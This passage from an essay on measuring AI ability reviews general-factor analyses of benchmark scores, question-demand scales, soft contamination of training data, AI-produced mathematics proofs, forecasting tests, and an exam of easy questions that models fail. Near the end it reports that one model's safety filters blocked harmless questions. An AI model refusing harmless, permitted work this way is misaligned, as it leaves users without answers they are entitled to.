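Three factors predicted the scores better than the average did, by a small but statistically significant margin. The advantage was clear on three of the four benchmarks. However, the average predicted better when the method used decision trees, though such methods fitted the data less well.

The two results are compatible. The same three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. A single number therefore seems unable to capture everything in the scores, but the extra information is not specifically economic. When Zhu predicted one economic score, he kept the other three as predictors. Withholding all four would better test whether the economic scores add anything new.

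### A general factor that may be weakening

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, although many scores were missing. For one analysis he used four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and writing short programs. He divided the models that had scores on all four into four periods.

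| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then appeared, separating models good at searching for a solution from those good at recalling facts. In his view, AI systems are becoming more specialised, although a general factor still exists.

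The last row has only four models, far too few to establish this. Subtracting the averages leaves at most three independent ways for four models to differ, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were random. One unusual model can change the result completely. Krakauer himself says that so little data cannot confirm the second dimension.

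The fall could also have occurred because models released within a few months of each other differ less than models released years apart, which lowers correlations. Scores on several of these benchmarks were also approaching the maximum by late 2024, leaving little variation to analyse. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing pool, the first component's share never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Zhu's larger and more recent sample also has one dominant factor.

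Krakauer looked for specialisation in another way, by removing the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of trade-offs that the general factor had hidden. But the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. If the leftover scores vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, this constraint alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

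Among models of the same general level, those that scored higher on competition mathematics also tended to score higher on graduate-level science, and those that scored higher on school mathematics tended to score higher on writing short programs. Models that were unusually good at one of these pairs for their general level tended to be unusually weak at the other.

### Why scores might rise together

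Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but companies improve them all because customers want them all.

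Time is the easiest cause to check. If newer models are better at everything, even unrelated abilities will appear to rise together. Krakauer removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Together with Zhu's result, this suggests that release date explains some of the general factor but probably not most of it. The adjustment also removes real progress, since any discovery that made later models better at everything would be part of the trend.

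Model size could have a similar effect. A larger model may be better at both law and chemistry because it can store more about each, even if nothing it learned about one helps with the other. Kearns adjusts for the number of weights but not for the amount or quality of training data.

Companies also train on much the same web text. This overlap can't by itself explain why some models are better than others. But if companies use a similar mixture of text and differ mainly in how much they use and how well they clean it, scores on every subject in the mixture will rise together because the training text covers them all, rather than because learning transfers from one subject to another.

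Scores might also rise together because developers optimise for the same tests, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Companies know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and a company with enough money can collect training data for all of them. Adjusting for date or size would not remove this effect, because two models of the same age and size can come from companies with very different budgets. Epoch AI concedes that its index may overestimate models whose developers optimised for its benchmarks. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also fits the contingent world, as does the second component that Claude models dominate.

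Experiments that change a model's training are better evidence than correlations. If the deep account is right, practice in one subject should improve the others. Yet when Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the models' programming scores hardly changed. This favours the contingent account for training after pretraining, but pretraining could still build something general that every later skill depends on. Li and Subramani found parts of models that matter for almost any task. Because tasks overlap in using these parts, they could produce a general factor without a single general ability, as Thomson described.

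Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers probably haven't trained them for, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a test close to this in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They first found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from psychology: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning.

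The average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. That supports a general factor that extends beyond the usual tests, although with ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. The picture version of the pattern test had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09). The models often misread images, and an ability like reading images may hardly affect the general factor if most benchmarks consist of text, even though it matters a great deal for this test.

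The general factor therefore supports the claim that models are broad better than it supports any explanation of why. Models that lead on one benchmark usually do well on many others, even after adjusting for their age or size. But this pattern could come either from transfer between subjects or from companies training their models on every subject separately.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

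A general factor also does little to predict whether a model will get a particular new question right. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict this by rating the questions themselves. Their method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

It rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

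Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten could answer a question at level 2, and about one in 10,000 at level 5, though the researchers did not test large groups of people to set the levels. A story about someone who doesn't know that her marble has been moved may be at level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for working with quantities.

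GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample and settled their disagreements, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs. Zhou and colleagues then built a profile for each of 15 language models:

1. Give the model all the questions and record which ones it gets right.

2. Choose one scale. At each level, keep only the questions that are no more demanding on any other scale, so that the chosen demand is the most likely reason for a failure.

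3. Plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve.

4. Use the curve to estimate the level at which the model would get half the questions right. This is its ability score.

5. Repeat for the other scales.

In the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, the second step left 3,785 questions that test knowledge of the natural sciences. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights had an ability score of 4.3 and answered 62% of them correctly. Repeating the hardest questions many times would push that percentage below 40% without changing the ability score. The ability score also does not depend on which other models are in the study, whereas a general factor can change whenever researchers add models to the sample.

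The profiles were uneven in ways that a single factor would hide. Knowledge scores depended mainly on a model's size. Reasoning models scored higher on logic and quantities, as expected, but also on picking out relevant information and understanding people's minds. These results agree with Krakauer's suggestion that recall and reasoning can improve separately, and don't depend on his four models.

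The ratings also help explain why tests with the same label give such different results. One 14-billion-weight reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the harder part of a benchmark based on mathematics olympiads. Each benchmark's creators present it as a test of mathematical reasoning, but a typical GSM8K question is at level 2 or below on the reasoning scales, while the olympiad questions are around level 4 and sometimes reach 5.

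For construct validity, the researchers required a benchmark to cover a wide range of difficulty in the abilities it claims to test and to place low demands on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied enough only on the scale for attention, the ability to find the relevant details in the text.

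### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The training data were the 19 numbers for each question and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

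The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from the program's training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its average fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The estimated chances of success were also realistic, with an average error of about 2 percentage points on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

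This is good evidence that success is related to general features of a question and not just the benchmark it comes from. Knowing that a task requires difficult logic and little specialist knowledge helps predict how a model will do, even without trying any examples of that task. All the questions were text with a short answer that a program could check, so *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School, goes too far in saying that the profile can predict performance on any task.

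"Unseen" here also means unseen by the prediction program. The language models may have trained on any of these tasks, and leaked test questions could affect both their scores and the predictions. The scale for unusual questions is meant to account for familiarity, but its ratings are GPT-4o's estimates, not the result of searching the training data. The results therefore show that researchers can predict where a model will succeed, without showing whether it succeeds through coverage or transfer.

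The predictions were least reliable for reasoning models. On withheld benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions, since even at level 5 the best models of the time got many answers right. Today's models are considerably stronger, so the scales will need harder questions to show where those models fail.

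## Leaked test questions, and problems with no known answer

Most benchmark scores, including those used to derive the general factor, come from questions that anyone can find on the web. The simplest explanation for high scores is that the training text contained the test questions, or others with the same solutions. Training sets have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, so they may include such an equivalent for almost any test question. A model trained on these equivalents could score well in many subjects and still do much worse on tasks that nobody had written about.

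GPT-3's developers searched its training data for test questions by matching runs of identical words, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched by meaning instead. They used Olmo 3, a model with public training data.

### Searching for equivalent questions

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a *semantic duplicate* of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, no matter how different the wording is. Training on semantic duplicates is called *soft contamination*.

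One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems for beginners, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3, 4]]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. MBPP's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and takes items off it until none remain. Olmo 3's pretraining data contain a function that goes through the list in order and calls itself on each inner list. The two programs share few words, but a model that has learned either one can pass the test.

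The search had four steps:

1. Collect all the data that Olmo 3's developers used after pretraining, plus a random 1% of the pretraining data. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text.

2. Convert every passage and every test question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar content have lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, and 1 means the same direction.

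3. For each test question, take up to 100 of the most similar passages from each of five training datasets.

4. Have a language model judge whether each passage is a duplicate, and have a stronger model recheck the ones it flags.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a website for programming competitions. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the developers have since fixed. They found nothing similar for MuSR, a set of computer-generated murder mysteries.

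Spiesberger and colleagues describe the MBPP and CodeForces figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false positives could make the figures too high. The judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs in a sample the researchers labelled by hand, so they added the second check. Each problem had up to 500 candidate passages, so if even 0.3% of unrelated passages got through both checks, about 78% of problems would appear to have a duplicate. The results for each problem's closest match are less vulnerable to this error, and they show duplicates for about 90% of MBPP problems and 28% of CodeForces problems.

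The figure for MBPP also reflects how basic its problems are. Any large collection of programs will include one that flattens a list, and a student who learned Python from a textbook would have practised equivalents of many MBPP problems. For an easy test, soft contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary training coverage. The CodeForces result is more surprising, although easier problems were more likely to have duplicates there too.

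Developers' usual filters remove very few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several filters on the pairs they had found. GPT-3's 13-word search removed 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs, and Olmo 3's filter did no better. The filter Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed less than 1% of either set. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

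Checking for leaked test questions by meaning is practical when the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions, about 5 million possible pairs, using both text matching and a judgement of meaning. A pretraining set can contain billions of documents, so the same check would take far more computation.

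### Training on the duplicates

A duplicate may be present without raising a model's score, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect. They split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark.

They used either exact copies or semantic duplicates that they generated. For MuSR, the semantic duplicates were new murder stories with the same or nearly the same logical structure. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning that the model trained on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

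| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Half with duplicates in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing (whole test) | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing (whole test) | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates, reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
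| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | Nothing (whole test) | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the score rose by more than 20 points on both halves, so the model had learned something that helps with MuSR's mysteries in general, rather than only memorising answers, perhaps because the mysteries all have the same kind of structure. Spiesberger and colleagues call it *shallow generalization* when training on some of a benchmark's questions improves performance on the rest, but not on related benchmarks.

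The evidence that the gains don't extend beyond the benchmark is weak, because two of the three related benchmarks were poor controls. For MuSR, the researchers used TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, barely above the roughly 24% expected from guessing, so a modest improvement in its reasoning might not have shown. For ZebraLogic, they used ARC-Challenge, which has science questions instead of logic puzzles.

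HumanEval is a much closer match for MBPP, since both consist of short Python problems. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, more than they raised the MBPP score. The size of this gain is uncertain because each HumanEval score has a standard error of almost 4 points, but one would expect a gain if practice on Python exercises made the model better at Python. Spiesberger and colleagues call the HumanEval result surprising and acknowledge that their controls were imperfect.

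They also fine-tuned the model on the most similar passages that were not duplicates. This made little difference on MuSR or MBPP and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%, which suggests that similarity of topic is not enough to raise scores. For MuSR, however, even the closest passages were not very similar, with a similarity of only about 0.4.

Olmo 3's scores on ZebraLogic suggest that leaked answers have a limited effect. Its score rose from 18% to 28.4% during a stage of training in which the researchers found no duplicates of test questions in the data. It then rose to 32.9% during reinforcement learning on data that contained about half of the test.

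In another experiment, the researchers tried to reproduce a realistic amount of soft contamination. About 40% of the passages in the top 0.1% by similarity to an MBPP problem were duplicates, which is about 4 in every 10,000 passages overall. They applied this rate to MuSR by adding four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries to 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. They then tested three models on 125 other mysteries.

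After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher than a copy fine-tuned without the duplicates. For two Qwen models, the differences were 9.9 and 11.4 points. Olmo 3's difference is partly due to the copy without duplicates getting worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The rate is also probably too high for MuSR, since it comes from the easiest of the programming tests and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

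An effect of about ten points could easily reverse the ranking of two models, but it is far smaller than the rise in many benchmark scores since GPT-3. Larger training sets may contain more duplicates, particularly now that developers use models to produce more training data by rephrasing text. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory. They also point out, against their own concern, that a developer may deliberately try to cover every common task in training, and that the resulting model can be useful even if it generalises poorly to uncommon ones.

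### Earlier tests of familiarity

Researchers had already tried to separate ability from familiarity by writing new test questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school mathematics problems in the style of the GSM8K benchmark. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had trained on the old ones or close equivalents. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Current models solve nearly all problems of this kind, so the comparison is no longer useful for testing them.

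Another approach is to keep a familiar task but change its rules. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 36 is 61, but in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten, it is 62. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) reports such tests on GPT-4 and other models. The models scored much lower under the changed rules, often even when a separate check showed that they had understood the change, though they usually still did better than guessing. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes such results, from 11 tasks, as evidence that the models have some abstract ability but also use narrow procedures that don't transfer easily.

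People would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a lower score alone doesn't prove that a model was reciting. The models tested are three years old. But the pattern matches ChatGPT's answers to the altered Monty Hall puzzles, which kept repeating the answer to the standard version.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined "training on the test task", which, like task contamination, means practice on a benchmark's type of question rather than on its actual questions. Newer models seemed better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task data before testing them, most of this advantage disappeared. Much of the apparent progress had therefore come from practice on the type of question being tested, though the models may also have gained real skill at the tasks.

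### Problems that people had not solved

A leaked answer cannot explain a model's success on a question that nobody has answered, but it is hard to establish that nobody has answered it. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems that had listed these ten as open, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature.

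In February 2026, eleven mathematicians avoided this difficulty by posing ten problems from their own unpublished research. They knew the solutions to the problems, called First Proof, but had never put them online. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least two of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

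Three months later, a model settled a problem that people had not solved. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs because some distances occur in many directions. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid with a spacing of 1 has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8n pairs, compared with about 2n at the original spacing.

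Better choices of distance for larger grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Its proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. One can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems in which many more pairs differ by a length of exactly 1. It then used known results in algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

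In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon and Bloom (2026) worked with other mathematicians to check and simplify the proof. They note that people had thought of using such number systems before. The new idea was to let the systems become more complicated without limit. They also say that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture, so a model that merely repeated the prevailing opinion would have been wrong.

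The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of n numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed in a small region around any point. The conjecture held that another polynomial map could then reverse it everywhere. For instance, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a determinant of 1, and the map from (x, y) to (x, y − x²) reverses it.

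In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

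A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the discovery (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. Cook may not have used the version that helped Alpöge, but one would expect this reply from a model whose training text predated the discovery.

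### Four thousand open problems

Individual successes do not show how often a model fails. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing problems in fields from geometry to cryptography. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried.

OpenAI did give that number for its next and much larger release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in algebra, geometry, computer science and other subjects. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. It solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer called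 the success rate "insanely impressive". Leech and Grietzer had also worked on the soft contamination study.

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

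The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues add that another 14 proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, says about 45% of the manuscripts included some Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. In about 38 of 290 cases Xena counted, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open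 since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for single objects that break a rule. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver of that region. Leech and colleagues report that the manuscript's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI obtained this result outside its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

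On 4 December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that have the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample.

### What a new proof rules out

The training data could contain a solution to one of these problems, even a reworded one, only if somebody had already solved it. Experts can miss an existing solution, as happened with the Erdős problems of October 2025. But missed solutions are not a plausible explanation for hundreds of results, including several on famous problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

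The training data did contain the methods. Spiesberger and colleagues count a passage as a duplicate if it supplies the insight needed for a test question. A model that proves a theorem with known tools has learned part of what it needs from published papers, as mathematicians do. The unit distance proof used results from number theory to answer a question about geometry. People had considered this connection before, but nobody had made it work. The proof is strong evidence that a model can combine ideas from different parts of mathematics in a new way.

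The unit distance proof is weaker evidence about transfer between task categories. OpenAI says it produced the proof with a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, but such models still train on a great deal of mathematics. Proving a new theorem is therefore a new task in a category that the training covered well, as new regression problems were for the small transformers. Unlike those problems, though, a theorem can be far harder than anything in the training data.

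Success in mathematics also doesn't establish success elsewhere, since training on mathematics alone did not reliably improve other abilities. A model or a person can also check a proof and discard it if it fails, so a success rate of 9% can still produce hundreds of theorems. A lawyer who received 4,000 opinions, of which 9% were sound, would have no comparable way to pick out the good ones. The results show great depth and considerable range within mathematics, but they can't show how broad the models' abilities are.

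### Forecasting as a test in many fields

Forecasting comes closer to a test of this kind across many subjects. If the model makes its forecast before the event, no training text contains the answer to a question about next month's inflation rate, an election or a court ruling. The model can still use what it learned about economics, politics or law.

Researchers usually score such forecasts with the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

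ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains only questions about events that have not yet happened when the models answer. In its first results, expert human forecasters did better than the best language model. Current models are far stronger than the ones tested then, so that result is weak evidence of how models and experts would compare today.

Many things that people ask about don't happen, so a forecaster can also get a good Brier score by always giving a low probability, without knowing anything about the subject. A fair test therefore has to compare the model with simple rules such as "nothing will change".

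Luck also affects the scores. Suppose the average scores of a model and a group of experts differ by 0.02, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√n for n independent questions, so it takes about 400 questions for the gap to reach twice the standard error. Comparing them separately in economics, politics and sport would take about 400 questions in each. Questions that depend on the same event, such as several about one election, provide less information than the same number of independent questions.

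The answers to old questions may be in the training data or in search results that the model can read. Testing models on events before they happen avoids both problems, but scoring takes longer because the testers have to wait for the outcomes.

Even then, forecasting is one type of task that covers many subjects, like the quiz that IBM's Watson won. A model could estimate probabilities well in every field and still be unable to draft a contract or repair a program. A closer equivalent to the mathematical results would use unpublished problems from many kinds of work. Specialists could follow the example of First Proof by setting tasks they had already completed but never released, such as translating an unpublished text, finding the fault in a private program or interpreting an experiment's data before its results appear.

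## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions that models get wrong

Models that prove new theorems still get some questions wrong that people find very easy. This unevenness is usually called *jaggedness*. It makes a broad model harder to rely on, because someone who has seen it do a hard task will expect it to manage an easier one.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter in each word of a multicoloured neon sign. Other questions have no picture. In these, the model might have to reverse a string of letters or answer a well-known riddle whose key condition has been changed.

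### Choosing questions that models had failed

The researchers, who work at Google, built the exam in five steps:

1. They wrote new questions that need no expert knowledge and that an advanced model would look absurd for failing.

2. They gave each question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This left 321 questions.

3. They wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout but not the skill required. Each variant also had to cause at least one failure. They managed this for 315 questions.

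4. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper. The researchers kept the 251 questions that at least three of them got right.

5. They checked for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, which removed another 115 families (a question and its variants). They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, leaving 136 families of four.

The second and third steps let in only questions that at least one model on the panel had failed, so the scores can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier set of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a similar filter, excluding any question that a leading model could answer at the time (University of Sydney, 2026).

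One failure in 20 answers is also a low bar for including a question. If all five models had a 95% chance of getting a question right each time, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one wrong answer. The exam therefore probably mixes real blind spots with questions that models nearly always get right. The filter also counts against the five models used for it, including GPT-5.5, which scored 84.5% on a single try. Comparing GPT-5.5 with later models therefore probably exaggerates their progress. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

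People got 90.8% of the final original questions right, typically in about a minute. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. The exam therefore shows that these models still make some mistakes that few people would expect of them, not that they are worse than people at easy questions.

### A model's ceiling and its reliability

A model's *ceiling* is what it can do at least once in several tries, and its *reliability* is what it can do every time. Reliability matters more when nobody checks the answers or when one mistake can spoil a long piece of work.

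Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times, without web search or other tools. They used the number of correct answers to each question to calculate the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six would all be right. If five of the six were right, that chance is only one in three. They then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right.

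The table shows the five best models and three others. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
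| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models average 86% in the last column. The exam requires 16 correct answers, and a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The 86% average matches the chance of getting five tries right (0.97⁵) only by coincidence.

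The models beat that figure because their errors are not independent. Suppose a model always fails the same three questions in a hundred and always gets the rest right. It scores 97% on one try, and still 97% if it has to answer each question correctly five times. Real models are partly like this. A mug half hidden behind another is equally hidden on every try, and the model's weights stay the same, so only the random choice of tokens differs.

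GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the extreme case. Its first three scores are almost identical, which means it got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and was very consistent on the others. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these questions, it is rarely because they lack the ability. They base this on a generous measure of the best a model can do, which counts a family of four questions as passed if the model gets any one of them right in any of 16 tries. Fourteen of the 18 models scored 100%. But a model that can read the colours on a whiteboard may still be unable to read them on a particular neon sign, and Astra's consistent failures look more like gaps in ability than bad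 luck.

These gaps seem to be small. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in the same family, and a single question usually accounted for most of a family's failures. Models from different companies often failed the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

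Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points in the last column because its provider's safety filters blocked some harmless questions. That column also has no human score for comparison. Each original question went to four people, who each tried it once, and all four were right on 86 of the 136. A person might well fail too if they had to answer 16 such questions in a row without a mistake.

### Pictures, and the limits of extra reasoning

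About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many wrong answers were nearly right, and more than half of the miscounts were off by one or had a single wrong element.

Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes after reading one failed answer for each combination of question and model. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, classed 72% of the errors as visual and agreed on the specific cause in 84% of cases. Visual errors are common partly because 58% of the questions include a picture. But the models were also less reliable on those questions. The nine best models got all 16 tries right in 83% to 97% of text-only families and 64% to 89% of families with pictures.

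Users can often choose how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Kelly and colleagues compared low and high settings. The table shows the percent chance of 16 correct answers out of 16, first at the low setting and then at the highest one tested.

| Type of question | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 55.1 → 97.5 | 57.2 → 98.3 | 77.7 → 83.3 |
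| Reasoning and language | 63.1 → 83.7 | 88.9 → 88.9 | 76.3 → 83.3 |
| Space and position | 67.9 → 73.1 | 72.3 → 90.1 | 53.8 → 74.3 |
| Vision | 66.8 → 69.9 | 83.7 → 90.2 | 58.3 → 62.4 |

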